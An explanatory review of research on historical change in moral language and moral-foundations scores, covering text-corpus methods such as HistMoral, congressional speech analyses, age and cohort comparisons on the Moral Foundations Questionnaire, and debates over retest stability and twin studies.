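In *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, Ramezani and colleagues applied the same technique to moral words. They suspected that many of these words began as concrete terms that English speakers then used as metaphors. They took moral words from a newer version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary and from the Historical Thesaurus of English, and tracked them in Google Books from the 1800s to the 1990s. The moral relevance of 396 words from the dictionary and 442 from the thesaurus rose markedly.

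For each of these words, they found the decade in which its moral relevance changed most. They then used present-day ratings of how concrete or abstract words are to compare its 100 nearest neighbours on the map in the three decades before and the three decades after. The neighbours became more abstract around the time of the change, much more so than at randomly chosen dates. For example, the neighbours of "worth" included currencies such as rubles and livres in the 1900s, and "valuable", "treasure" and "dignity" by the 1950s.

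Dictionary records covering about a thousand years show the same pattern. In 242 of 273 metaphorical links between morality and another subject, a word from the other subject took on a moral meaning. Compound words offer some further support. Ramezani and colleagues found that moral compounds generally became more abstract, relative to their parts, than other compounds of similar frequency. For example, "blackmail" is much more abstract than "black" and "mail", whereas "armchair" is about as concrete as its parts.

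These results suggest that word counts overstate moral language in earlier decades because they include literal uses of words that now have moral meanings. This would exaggerate any fall in moral language and hide part of any rise. Modern word lists also leave out obsolete moral words, which makes the earlier counts too low. Ramezani and colleagues did not study words that lost their moral meaning, so their results do not show which error is larger.

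### Reconstructing past moral associations

In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (2026), Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues used a system called HistMoral to try to estimate the moral views of people who can no longer be surveyed, such as what Americans of the 1880s thought of gambling. HistMoral starts from a modern experiment in which people read a word and gave the first words that came to mind. The experiment covered over 12,000 words and collected 100 responses to each.

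HistMoral has two scores. Moral relevance is the share of responses that appear on a list of moral words. Moral polarity is the number of positive moral responses minus the number of negative ones, divided by twice the total number of responses, plus 0.5. Suppose "smoking" drew 100 responses, of which 18 were negative moral words, such as "bad", and 2 were positive. Its relevance would be 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20, and its polarity would be (2 − 18) ÷ 200 + 0.5 = 0.42, slightly below the neutral value of 0.5.

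Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these scores from American texts of the 2000s, using which words appeared next to each other and embeddings from BERT, a language model. They then gave it texts from earlier decades, as far back as the 1850s, and treated its predictions as estimates of what people would have said at the time. The texts came from the Corpus of Historical American English. They trained a second version on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

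For modern words not used in training, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with people's responses, for both relevance and polarity, so they captured a little under half of the variation between words. Testing the historical estimates is harder, and Ramezani and colleagues relied on cases where they thought the answer was clear. As expected, names of diseases and political leaders scored higher on moral relevance than random words or names. Countries and other parties to major wars scored higher on relevance and more negatively on polarity in wartime than in peacetime, but only by 0.15 and 0.17 SD. The score for "axis" jumped in the 1940s and peaked again in the 2000s, when President George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil".

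Among 117 categories of things, diseases gained moral relevance between the 1850s and the 2000s, while supernatural beings, such as gods, devils and ghosts, lost it. These trends were slow, with no category moving by more than about 0.06 standard deviations a decade on average, based on the spread between concepts, not people. A concept's frequency had almost no relationship with its moral relevance (a correlation of 0.08), so the two measures capture different things.

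The result for diseases may be partly an artefact of the word list. HistMoral's moral words come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists "disease" and "sick" as purity vices. A person who answers "sick" to "cholera" is probably thinking of illness, but the answer still raises cholera's moral relevance. Ramezani and colleagues removed 13 ambiguous words, including "clean" and "dirt", but not "disease" or "sick".

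The network was trained to relate text to people's associations using only data from the 2000s, so its estimates for 1850 are accurate only if the relationship was similar then. BERT was also trained mainly on modern writing. The correlation of 0.67 in the 2000s does not show how quickly accuracy declines in earlier decades.

Even perfect estimates would show only which issues people moralise, not how much weight they give each moral concern. If smoking gained moral relevance, people may have begun to care more about harm, or they may have learned that smoking causes cancer and applied the same concern to a new case. The decline in the moral relevance of supernatural beings is more suggestive of a change in priorities, because reverence for the sacred is a large part of purity, but it could also mean that people came to treat ghosts and devils as entertainment.

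### Tracing a change to newspaper articles

News coverage can change a subject's moral associations much faster. Ramezani and colleagues (2021) devised a way to find the articles responsible. They collected every *New York Times* article that mentioned a particular person or country, kept the sentences about that subject, and used Xie and colleagues' method to score each month's coverage. When the score changed abruptly, they sorted the articles into ten topics and recalculated the score without each topic in turn. The topic whose removal brought the score closest to its earlier level was the most likely source of the change.

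The main example is Bill Clinton, whose coverage became more negative between December 1997 and March 1998. The method traced this change to a topic whose typical words included "lawyer", "Starr", "Lewinsky" and "Jones". Kenneth Starr was the prosecutor investigating Clinton, and Monica Lewinsky was the former White House intern with whom Clinton had an affair. The same topic contributed most to a change in language about betrayal. An older statistical technique found a set of articles with about as much influence on the score, but their typical words, such as "plan", "political" and "patience", had no obvious connection with the scandal.

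The method can detect changes over even shorter periods. In 94,732 articles about the pandemic from ten American news organisations, words related to subversion became more strongly associated with Donald Trump between mid-May and the start of June 2020. The method traced this change to coverage of George Floyd's death and the protests that followed.

None of this requires a change in how much weight people give to each moral concern. Readers in 1998 may have thought as badly of betrayal as they had in 1996 and just learned something new about Clinton. Ramezani and colleagues make few claims about causes, and treat the topics as a proxy for events that might have changed people's views.

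HistMoral's results for the *New York Times* also show a short-term cycle, with political topics having higher moral relevance in presidential election years and lower relevance afterwards. Comparing an election year with the following year could therefore suggest a decline in moral concern that reflects only the end of the campaign. Words that gained moral relevance in the newspaper during a year also tended to become more frequent in congressional speeches.

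The amount and type of moral language also depend on the outlet. *MOKA* (2023), a study of how news media report moral events, found that strongly partisan outlets used the most moral language and centrist outlets the least. News contained very little about purity but far more about authority than social media did, because so much of it covers politicians and other leaders. *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* describes research in which the right-wing site Breitbart emphasised loyalty and authority, while the left-wing Huffington Post emphasised care and fairness. If partisan outlets gained a larger share of the market, moral language in the news would increase even if no journalist or reader changed their values. Twenty years of articles from a single newspaper avoid this problem, but they reflect the decisions of one set of editors, at a paper with a liberal reputation.

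### Moral language in Congress

Speeches are useful because researchers know who gave them, when, and for which party. *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* (Wang and Inbar, 2020) analyses 2,630,688 House and Senate speeches from between 1981 and 2017. It starts in 1981 because Democrats had controlled both chambers almost continuously for the previous fifty years, so it would have been impossible to separate the effect of being a Democrat from the effect of being in the majority.

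They chose a few seed words for the virtues and vices of each foundation, and used embeddings to measure how close each speech was to them in meaning. The seed words for the virtues of authority, for example, were "authority", "obey", "respect" and "tradition". A speech about deference to elders could score highly on authority without using any of these words. This makes the results less sensitive to the choice of words than an ordinary word count. The scores also agreed well with human readers' judgements.

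Democrats and Republicans differed little over the whole period. Democrats used more language about the virtues of care and fairness, by 0.15 and 0.17 SD, and the parties did not differ significantly in the other eight categories. This is surprising, because conservatives score considerably higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity when they answer questionnaires.

Losing power had a more consistent effect. In both the House and the Senate, members of the minority party used more moral language in seven of the ten categories, and the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. But in both chambers, the majority talked more about the virtues of authority. That makes sense, since politicians have more reason to praise respect and obedience when they are in charge. In the House, the majority also talked more about the virtues of fairness.

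Wang and Inbar also studied 687,360 tweets that members of Congress posted between January 2016 and January 2018. In these tweets, Democrats used more moral language than Republicans in every category, including loyalty, authority and purity, by 0.19 to 0.39 SD. After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016, Democrats' use of moral language rose by 0.17 to 0.45 SD, depending on the category. The largest increase for Republicans was 0.22 SD. Democrats' use jumped at the election itself in nine of the ten categories.

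It seems unlikely that Democratic politicians' moral priorities changed this much in such a short time. Wang and Inbar suggest other explanations. People defend their group more strongly when it is under threat, and politicians out of power tend to speak in more black-and-white terms. Parties trying to win back a majority also have a strategic reason to moralise, because moral messages spread further and motivate supporters. The study does not separate strategy from sincere alarm, but either could change what politicians say without changing their values.

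The reaction in 2016 may also have been unusually large. In the speeches, control of the presidency had only small effects, of 0.05 to 0.07 SD, and the party that had lost it did not always use more moral language. Wang and Inbar note that Trump was especially polarising, that many people had expected Hillary Clinton to win, and that politicians may behave differently on Twitter. A researcher who compared only the start and end of this period could mistake a reaction to one election for a lasting moral change.

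### Do texts reveal what people value?

Long-term studies of moral language usually assume that published texts reflect the attitudes of the wider population. Jetter states this assumption in his study of two centuries of books, and supports it with research linking language to behaviour such as saving, cheating and voting. But some of his own comparisons show that word frequencies also depend heavily on the type of text. Words for care and fairness make up 0.26 per cent of the New Testament and 0.89 per cent of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. This doesn't mean that the diplomats who drafted the Agenda cared more than three times as much about others as the early Christians did.

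Authors and politicians are also unusual people, and they write for a purpose. Hart and colleagues observe that books both reflect the concerns of their time and are meant to influence readers. They found that the use of moral words changed in similar ways in presidential inaugural addresses and American books, so the trends are probably not limited to books. However, presidents and published authors both belong to a small, educated group that addresses a large audience, so the agreement between them is weak evidence about everyone else.

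Private individuals' writing allows a more direct test. In *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), Brendan Kennedy and colleagues compared 107,798 Facebook updates by 2,691 English speakers with their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The strength of the relationship varied between foundations. An earlier presentation of the research, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), reported that people who used more virtue words scored higher on care and purity, while people who used more vice words scored lower on authority.

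The result for authority supports the suspicion that the surge of words like "rebel" in books of the late 1960s did not reflect growing respect for authority. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) concludes from the Facebook research that people express moral concerns through far more than openly moral words. Methods that use embeddings should capture more of this language than dictionaries do.

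But a link between word use and values across people at one time may not hold over time. Even if people who care more about purity always use more purity words than their contemporaries, everyone's use of those words could fall because writing fashions changed, while everyone cared just as much. To rule this out, researchers need to compare texts with surveys from the same years.

Ramezani and colleagues made one such comparison in their 2026 paper, using survey data from Gallup, and found that concepts gained moral associations as public concern about related issues grew. This is good evidence that texts can show which issues trouble people. It does not test whether texts can show how much weight people give a moral foundation, since public concern about an issue may grow because the problem has got worse.

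Researchers cannot check the foundations directly for most of the period these studies cover, because the Moral Foundations Questionnaire dates only from 2011. Even the more recent book collections overlap with it by only about a decade. The World Values Survey goes back to 1981, but it was not designed to measure the five foundations. Researchers could still use its questions on subjects such as obedience, religion and sexual conduct to partly check the later trends in authority and purity words, though not the steep fall in purity words before 1980.

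## Do older and younger people weight the foundations differently?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is recent, but its respondents were born at very different times, so differences between older and younger people could reflect past change in moral priorities. Most studies find that older people score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. The size of the gap varies a lot between studies, and some or all of it could come from aging rather than from being born earlier.

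### Half a million people and a very small correlation

*Age and Moral Foundations* (Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón, 2021) combined results from 239 samples, with 492,298 participants in total, and found that scores on all five foundations rose only slightly with age. Two national studies found larger differences, one of New Zealanders (Milojev, Osborne and colleagues, 2014, *Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation Predict Different Moral Signatures*) and one of Swedes (Nilsson, 2023, *Measurement Invariance of Moral Foundations across Population Strata*). *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) lists the correlations between age and each score.

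| Study | People | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón | 492,298 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Nilsson (Sweden) | 2,282 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Milojev and colleagues (New Zealand) | 3,635 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.06 means age accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in scores. Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón therefore call the relationships null or irrelevant in size, and conclude that people's moral profiles are quite stable over the lifespan. Zakharin and Bates describe the same figures as a small but consistent increase, which could add up to a substantial gap over many decades.

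Part of the disagreement comes from using correlations, because a correlation depends on how widely ages vary in a sample. Suppose scores rise by 0.013 standard deviations (SDs) with each year of age. The correlation equals this yearly rise multiplied by the SD of age, so it would be 0.18 among adults whose ages have an SD of 14 years, but only 0.04 among students whose ages have an SD of 3 years. Psychologists often recruit students, so an average across hundreds of samples may understate the difference between 18-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

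For most foundations, the average age of a sample explained between 9 and 25 per cent of the variation in the correlations. For loyalty, average age and political ideology together explained 41 per cent. One possible reason is that scores do not rise evenly throughout life, and Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón call for research into this.

The three rows also differ in whether relative weights change with age. In the combined samples, all five scores rise by similar amounts, so older people rank the foundations much as younger people do. Older people may simply tend to choose higher numbers on any questionnaire. In New Zealand, the binding foundations rise much more steeply than care, so older people give them more weight relative to care. Sweden shows no such split between the binding foundations and the others, since authority rises no faster than fairness and purity no faster than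 care.

### British and American adults on the newer questionnaire

Zakharin and Bates analysed MFQ-2 answers from 1,659 British and about 830 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The British participants were 41 years old on average and the Americans 39. Zakharin and Bates counted proportionality as a binding foundation alongside loyalty, authority and purity, following the pattern that Atari and colleagues found in the United States.

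The table gives average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the difference associated with each decade of age. The differences come from dividing the published coefficients by the standard deviation of age in each sample, which was 14.0 years in Britain and 14.9 in the United States.

| Foundation | Average, UK | Average, US | SD per decade of age, UK | SD per decade of age, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
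| Care | 3.98 | 4.05 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Equality | 2.94 | 2.88 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Proportionality | 3.63 | 3.63 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Loyalty | 2.88 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Authority | 3.16 | 3.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Purity | 2.20 | 2.26 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| All four binding foundations | 2.97 | 2.93 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The age differences in care, and in proportionality in Britain, were not statistically significant. Equality fell with age in both countries, while proportionality rose in the United States, so the single fairness scale in the MFQ-1 may combine two opposite trends. Atari and colleagues had also found that equality fell slightly with age and proportionality rose slightly.

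Zakharin and Bates calculate that an 80-year-old would score 0.78 SD higher than an 18-year-old on the binding foundations. The gap is about 1.1 SD in the United States and 0.6 SD in Britain, and the 0.78 figure matches the average of these two gaps weighted by sample size.

The ranking of the two groups of foundations also changes with age. On the fitted American line, an 18-year-old averages about 3.6 on care and equality and 2.6 on the binding foundations, while an 80-year-old averages 3.3 on care and equality and 3.5 on the binding foundations. In Britain the two scores are almost level by age 80. However, much of the older group's binding score comes from proportionality, which people of all ages rate highly.

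Including proportionality also makes the age gap smaller, because proportionality varies less with age than loyalty, authority and purity do. The gap between 18- and 80-year-olds in the US is about 0.8 points on the questionnaire's scale with proportionality and 1.0 without it. In Britain, it is about 0.4 and 0.6 respectively.

The estimated gap between ages 18 and 80 assumes that a linear trend continues up to 80, an age few participants can have reached, since it is nearly three standard deviations above the mean in both samples. Older people who take paid online surveys may also differ from others their age, for instance in education or religion, and it is hard to know whether that makes the gap look larger or smaller.

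The scale may also be too narrow to capture some age differences, because the most common care scores were close to the maximum and the most common purity scores were close to the minimum. Two people who both answer 5 to every care statement get the same score even if one cares much more, so the flat line for care could hide a real difference. Young people who score 1 on purity cannot score lower, which could make the age gap in purity look too small.

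Zakharin and Bates suggest that they found stronger relationships with age than the meta-analysis because the MFQ-2 is a better measure. Better measurement can explain only a little of the difference. Because of random error, an observed correlation is proportional to the square root of the scale's reliability, so raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase a correlation of 0.06 to only about 0.08. Zakharin and Bates found correlations of 0.18 and 0.28 for loyalty. Milojev and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.29 with the older questionnaire. Differences between the samples, including the spread of ages, are a more likely explanation.

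*Adult Age, Moral Foundations, and Moral Stereotyping* (2026) describes two experiments. Older participants rated care and fairness higher than younger participants did in both, but rated the binding foundations higher in only one. Participants expected a typical older adult to rate care and fairness lower than a younger adult would, the reverse of the actual ratings. Older participants guessed young people's answers more accurately than younger participants guessed older people's.

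### Students, parents and grandparents

In *Generational Change?*, Friesen (2019) compared college students with their parents and grandparents. Each older generation scored higher on every foundation, and the differences were especially large for authority and purity.

Comparing relatives helps rule out some explanations for age differences. In a general sample, the 80-year-olds and 20-year-olds may come from different kinds of family. For example, more of the young people may have immigrant parents or have grown up in cities. A grandmother and her granddaughter share some of their genes, and often a religious background and a home region. If they still differ on purity, the makeup of the sample is a less likely reason. Friesen's results also show that children do not simply copy their parents' weightings, at least by the time they are at college.

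Like any single survey, the comparison cannot separate ageing from cohort effects. It also introduces a difference in parenthood, because everyone in the two older generations has had children and few of the students are likely to have. The students are all at college, while many of their grandparents probably never attended.

### How much change could the age gap imply?

A gap of 0.78 SD over the 62 years from 18 to 80 is about 0.13 SD per decade of age. To see what this could mean for a population, let *a* be the effect of growing ten years older on a person's binding score, and *c* the effect of being born ten years later. In a single survey, someone who is ten years older was also born ten years earlier, so

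*a* − *c* = 0.13.

The table shows three ways to satisfy this equation, assuming there are no period effects and the population's mix of ages stays the same.

| Explanation of the gap | Same people, ten years later | People of the same age, ten years later | Population average, ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cohort | No change | −0.13 SD | −0.13 SD |
| Half and half | +0.065 SD | −0.065 SD | −0.065 SD |
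| All ageing | +0.13 SD | No change | No change |

If the gap is entirely a cohort effect, the average person a decade from now will score at about the 45th percentile of today's population. The fall would be slightly smaller in a country where people are living longer or having fewer children. For example, if the average age rose by one year over the decade, the average birth year would advance by only nine years, and scores would drop by about 0.11 SD.

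Zero and 0.13 are the limits only if ageing never lowers binding scores and later generations never start out with higher ones. We can't confirm either condition from a single survey. For example, if scores rose by 0.20 SD with each decade of ageing, and each generation started 0.07 SD higher than the one born ten years earlier, the survey would show the same gap of 0.13, but the population average would be rising.

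The size of the gap is also uncertain. The British data imply a maximum fall of 0.10 SD a decade, and the American data a maximum of 0.17. If ages in the other studies varied as widely, with an SD of about 14 or 15 years, the meta-analysis would imply only about 0.04 SD a decade, and New Zealand's results for authority and purity would imply about 0.2.

### Is it age or generation?

Research on political attitudes gives some support to the cohort explanation. The National Centre for Social Research's *Towards a more liberal Britain* (2024) found that year of birth explained liberal or conservative views much better than age did in British surveys from 1986 to 2023. However, those surveys did not measure the moral foundations, and the result depends on the method used to separate age from cohort.

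The difference between countries is also slight evidence against a purely biological effect of ageing. British and American bodies age in much the same way, but binding scores rose almost twice as steeply with age in the American sample. This could be due to differences in national history, in how adults live, or in who signs up for paid surveys.

Zakharin and Bates expect both processes to be at work. For the cohort effect, they propose that each generation is moving towards higher care and lower purity. If so, older people should score lower on care and much higher on purity. In their data, care was flat across ages, and purity had a shallower slope than loyalty or authority in both countries. Care scores clustered near the top of the scale and purity scores near the bottom, which may have hidden the expected pattern. Zakharin and Bates treat this clustering as a sign that the population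 has shifted, but it shows only that people now score high on care and low on purity, and earlier generations may have done the same.

Zakharin and Bates suggest that ageing may affect the foundations through adult roles, as people who have a job and children may come to value stability, authority and loyalty more because they depend on them. *Examining the Relationship Between Marital (and Parental) Status and Moral Foundations* (Castilla-Estévez, 2024) combined 12 samples with 24,521 people and found that parents scored higher than people without children on loyalty (by 0.31 SD), authority (0.36) and purity (0.36). Parents scored only 0.09 SD higher on care, and the two groups did not differ significantly on fairness.

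This fits the idea that parenthood strengthens the binding foundations, but the comparison did not adjust for age, and parents tend to be older. If the parents were 15 years older on average, an age difference of 0.13 SD per decade would produce a gap of 0.19 SD, more than half of the gap Castilla-Estévez found. The causation could also run the other way. Castilla-Estévez argues that people with stronger binding values are more likely to have children, and that a wider shift towards individual freedom may help explain falling birth rates.

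Even if parenthood caused the whole difference of roughly 0.34 SD between parents and non-parents, it would explain only part of the age gap. If four-fifths of 80-year-olds were parents and no 18-year-olds were, parenthood would raise the older group's average by 0.27 SD, about a third of the 0.78 SD gap. Some other effect of ageing, or a cohort effect, would have to account for the rest. Most people who become parents do so before their mid-forties, so an effect of parenthood should make scores rise in early adulthood and then level off. Zakharin and Bates fitted straight lines, so their results can't show whether scores level off.

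The evidence on marriage is less consistent. Across 26 samples, people in more committed relationships scored 0.12 SD higher on loyalty, but results varied widely and the difference for authority was not significant. In a smaller set of 6,982 people, the gap between those who had ever been in a committed relationship and those who never had was larger than the gap between married and unmarried people. Castilla-Estévez takes this as a sign that moral profiles are stable and do not depend on current relationship status. But marriage could also have an effect that continues after divorce, and people who have never had a committed relationship are probably younger on average.

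### Asking the same age groups again

The most direct way to find out whether the population is changing would be to give the same questionnaire to representative samples of people of the same age in different years, such as 50-year-olds in 2026 and 2036. If the whole gap comes from ageing, the two groups should have the same average. If it comes from cohort effects, the later group should score about 0.13 SD lower. A period effect could also produce a drop, but the population's weightings would have changed in either case. Reliably detecting a drop of 0.13 SD would take about 930 people of the chosen age in each survey, and detecting a drop half as large would take about 3,700.

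No such series seems to exist for the moral foundations. The closest thing is the data from YourMorals.org, where volunteers complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024) used 232,975 American responses to the MFQ-1 from 2011 to 2020 in *Do moral values change with the seasons?* But they were looking for seasonal cycles, so they removed any steady trend from the data before analysing it. Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) also removed steady trends to look for seasonal cycles in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, which used 13 years of answers to the site's Schwartz Value Survey. That survey measures ten broad values, including conformity and tradition, which tend to correlate with the binding foundations.

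The seasonal results are still a warning for anyone planning a repeated survey. Americans endorsed the binding foundations most in spring and autumn and least in summer and winter. The effect on individuals was small, with a coefficient of 0.08, but if endorsement rises and falls in a regular cycle, its high and low points differ by around 0.2 SD. By Zakharin and Bates's figures, that is more than the largest change a decade of cohort replacement would produce. Surveys in March 2026 and June 2036 could therefore show a large fall even if nothing lasting had changed.

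A crisis may change people's scores less than the passage of time does. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement* reports no change in the scores of people who took the questionnaire in 2019 or early 2020 and again between mid-March and early May 2020, when the pandemic had reached the United States. Friesen's follow-up survey, however, suggested that scores may be unstable even over short periods.

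Restoring the long-term trend to the YourMorals data would not settle the question by itself, because different volunteers took part each year. In data from a later year, Hohm and colleagues found that the mix of volunteers varied with the season, with more women in spring and more older and wealthier people in summer and winter. Over a decade the mix could change much more. If conservatives scored 0.8 SD higher than liberals on the binding foundations, and their share of the volunteers rose from 20 to 35 per cent, the average would rise by 0.12 SD, enough to hide almost all of the fall that the cohort explanation predicts. Researchers would need to compare volunteers of the same age, politics and religion in each year, and even then could not rule out other changes in who chose to visit the site.

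## How much do one person's scores change over the years?

Researchers can observe change directly by giving the same people a questionnaire twice, instead of inferring it from differences between old and young people. The few studies that have done this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire found different levels of stability in people's scores, partly because one of the most cited used a very poor measure. With better measures, most people's answers look fairly stable over two or three years. But this stability is weak evidence about whether a whole population's moral weightings are changing.

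### Rank and average

Psychologists usually measure stability with a retest correlation, which compares people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if a person's first score doesn't help predict their second. A change in the average does not affect the correlation. The table shows purity scores for four people in each of two imaginary towns whose scores were identical at the start.

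| | Both towns, 2010 | First town, 2020 | Second town, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| David | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with 2010 | | 1 | 0 |

In the first town, everyone came to care less about purity, yet the retest correlation is perfect. In the second, everyone's purity score moved by one or two points and the correlation is zero, but the town's average stayed the same.

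A population's average can also shift through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger generations take their place, even if no individual changes. This requires each generation's average to stay roughly the same throughout adult life, but individuals can still move up or down within their generation.

### The Australian twins

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and colleagues surveyed Australian twins in about 2008 and again in about 2010. They reasoned that if the moral foundations are innate and give rise to people's politics, scores should be stable, partly heritable, and able to predict later changes in political attitudes. Their results went against all three expectations. Individuals' scores varied substantially between the two surveys and were less stable than their political attitudes, and changes in the scores explained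 little of the change in those attitudes.

They also found little evidence that the scores were heritable. Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are no more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute little to differences in that trait.

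Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal in 2014. He published his review in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, where he praised the design but argued that the first survey had hardly measured the foundations. That survey had only ten questions, two per foundation, while the second used a 20-item version of the questionnaire. All ten asked for ratings of relevance, a format that less educated respondents find harder. Haidt and his colleagues had left three of the ten out of the standard 30-item version because they lowered its reliability or added nothing.

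Haidt compared the study to checking whether two mountains had changed by having his eight-year-old son draw one twice and photographing the other twice. The drawings would differ more than the photographs even if neither mountain had changed. The photographed mountain stands for political ideology, which the twins' survey measured with 23 questions.

### How much can poor measurement explain?

The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. Haidt estimated it from the answers of 28,596 people who completed a longer questionnaire in 2008. The two-question scales had an average reliability of 0.532, and the four-question scales from the second survey averaged 0.706.

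Random errors on one occasion are unrelated to those on the other, so they pull the retest correlation down. Even if nobody's real moral weighting changed, the expected correlation would be only

√(reliability of first survey × reliability of second survey) = √(0.532 × 0.706) = 0.61.

The same calculation gives a ceiling for each foundation.

| Foundation | Reliability, two questions | Reliability, four questions | Retest correlation if nobody changed |
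|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.498 | 0.679 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.473 | 0.715 | 0.58 |
| Loyalty | 0.504 | 0.603 | 0.55 |
| Authority | 0.496 | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| Purity | 0.689 | 0.811 | 0.75 |

If the ideology scale had a reliability of 0.9 in both surveys, its ceiling would be 0.9. Two equally stable traits would then have retest correlations of about 0.6 and 0.9, and ideology would look far more stable only because it was measured better. Researchers can correct for this by dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling. For instance, an observed correlation of 0.40 would suggest a true one of about 0.65. The correction doesn't make every low correlation high, so people's real weightings may have changed as well, even if Haidt's objection is correct.

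Poor measurement also lowers estimates of heritability. If genes accounted for 40 per cent of the real differences in a trait, a scale with a reliability of 0.532 would show a heritability of only 0.40 × 0.532, or about 21 per cent. Later twin studies have reopened the question of heritability.

Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales. The scales' reliability in their own data was reasonably good, and in a larger dataset the scores from two questions correlated at between 0.73 and 0.88 with scores from four. Haidt replied that the four-question scores included the same two questions, which guarantees a high correlation. He averaged two columns of random digits, then averaged four columns including those two, and found a correlation of 0.744 between the averages. (The expected figure is about 0.71.)

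He also thought the relevance format made the short scales look more reliable than they were, because some people rate everything as highly relevant and others use the middle of the scale. In a nationally representative American survey, all the relevance questions together had a reliability of 0.89, although they covered five supposedly different concerns. The questions that asked for agreement with moral statements had a reliability of 0.70.

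Haidt's criticism of the comparison with ideology is convincing. But a study that measured the foundations too poorly to show instability cannot show stability either, so evidence of stability has to come from other surveys.

### Retests with the full questionnaire

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) cites two earlier studies that gave the same people the MFQ-1 twice, about a month apart. Graham and colleagues found retest correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity. Curry and colleagues found lower correlations, from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity.

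Graham and colleagues' retest correlations are almost as high as random error allows. The full care scale had a retest correlation of 0.71, and its reliability in Haidt's data was 0.707. But Graham and colleagues retested 123 students, whereas Curry and colleagues retested 137 people with an average age of 53. The lower correlations in the older group are a little surprising, since people usually expect the young to be less settled in their views.

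In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) reanalysed public data from a longer panel (a study that surveys the same people repeatedly) by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith. He used the answers of 127 people who completed the questionnaire three times, with about two and a half years between the first and second surveys and about a year between the second and third. He calculated a retest correlation for each moral statement, then averaged the results for each foundation.

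| Foundation | Correlation over 2.5 years | Correlation over 1 year | Answers that switched sides over 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.69 | 0.81 | 13% |
| Fairness | 0.71 | 0.73 | 16% |
| Loyalty | 0.72 | 0.76 | 13% |
| Authority | 0.68 | 0.81 | 17% |
| Purity | 0.73 | 0.83 | 20% |

The last column shows how many people switched between agreeing and disagreeing with a statement. Over the same two and a half years, between 44 and 51 per cent of answers changed in some way, so most changes were in how strongly people agreed or disagreed.

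The ceiling of 0.61 for a two-question scale is too low for studies that repeat identical questions, which is why answers to a single statement could correlate at about 0.7. The ceiling is based on Haidt's reliabilities, which measure how well the questions on a scale agree with one another and so count as error anything that affects only one question. For example, one of the fairness statements is about inherited wealth, and a person's settled opinion on that subject counts as error. But a settled opinion lasts, so it raises the retest correlation when the same statement is used again. The ceiling is a better guide to the twin study, because at least three of the original ten questions did not reappear there.

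Comparing the two intervals in Rehren's table gives a rough idea of how much real change there was. The correlations average 0.79 over one year and 0.71 over two and a half. Suppose random error lowers both by the same proportion, and real change accumulates at a steady rate. Then

- 0.79 = *r* × *s*, and
- 0.71 = *r* × *s*^2.5,

where *r* is the effect of random error and *s* is the correlation between people's real views one year apart. Solving these gives *r* ≈ 0.85 and *s* ≈ 0.93. On these assumptions, people's real views would correlate at about 0.83 after two and a half years, and random error would account for about half of the gap between the observed 0.71 and a perfect correlation.

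Extending the calculation to ten years gives a correlation of only about 0.5, but this figure is hard to trust because the sample is small and people may fluctuate around a lasting personal level. In that case, the correlation would fall for a few years and then stop falling. Telling lasting levels from slow drift takes more surveys over a longer time. *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems* applied a model designed to separate the two to data on political beliefs in the Netherlands and the United States, spanning up to ten years.

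People can also change their answers within days. Rehren asked 241 people to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. The average retest correlation was 0.67, and between 6 and 20 per cent of people switched sides on each dilemma. That is about as much switching as the moral statements showed over two and a half years. The comparison is loose because dilemmas are designed to be difficult, but it suggests that some apparent changes of mind are just hesitation. Rehren also found that the changes could not easily be explained by people reconsidering in light of reasons.

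### Does ideology shape the scores?

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith revisited the dispute over the twin study in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), using three datasets from two countries. They report that measurement problems did not explain the earlier results. Political attitudes were consistently stable, and there was "some evidence" that they predicted moral foundation scores better than the scores predicted political attitudes. Hatemi said in a Penn State article that when people's own party does something that conflicts with their morals, they often find a reason to call it moral or fair: "We tailor what we find acceptable to our politics."

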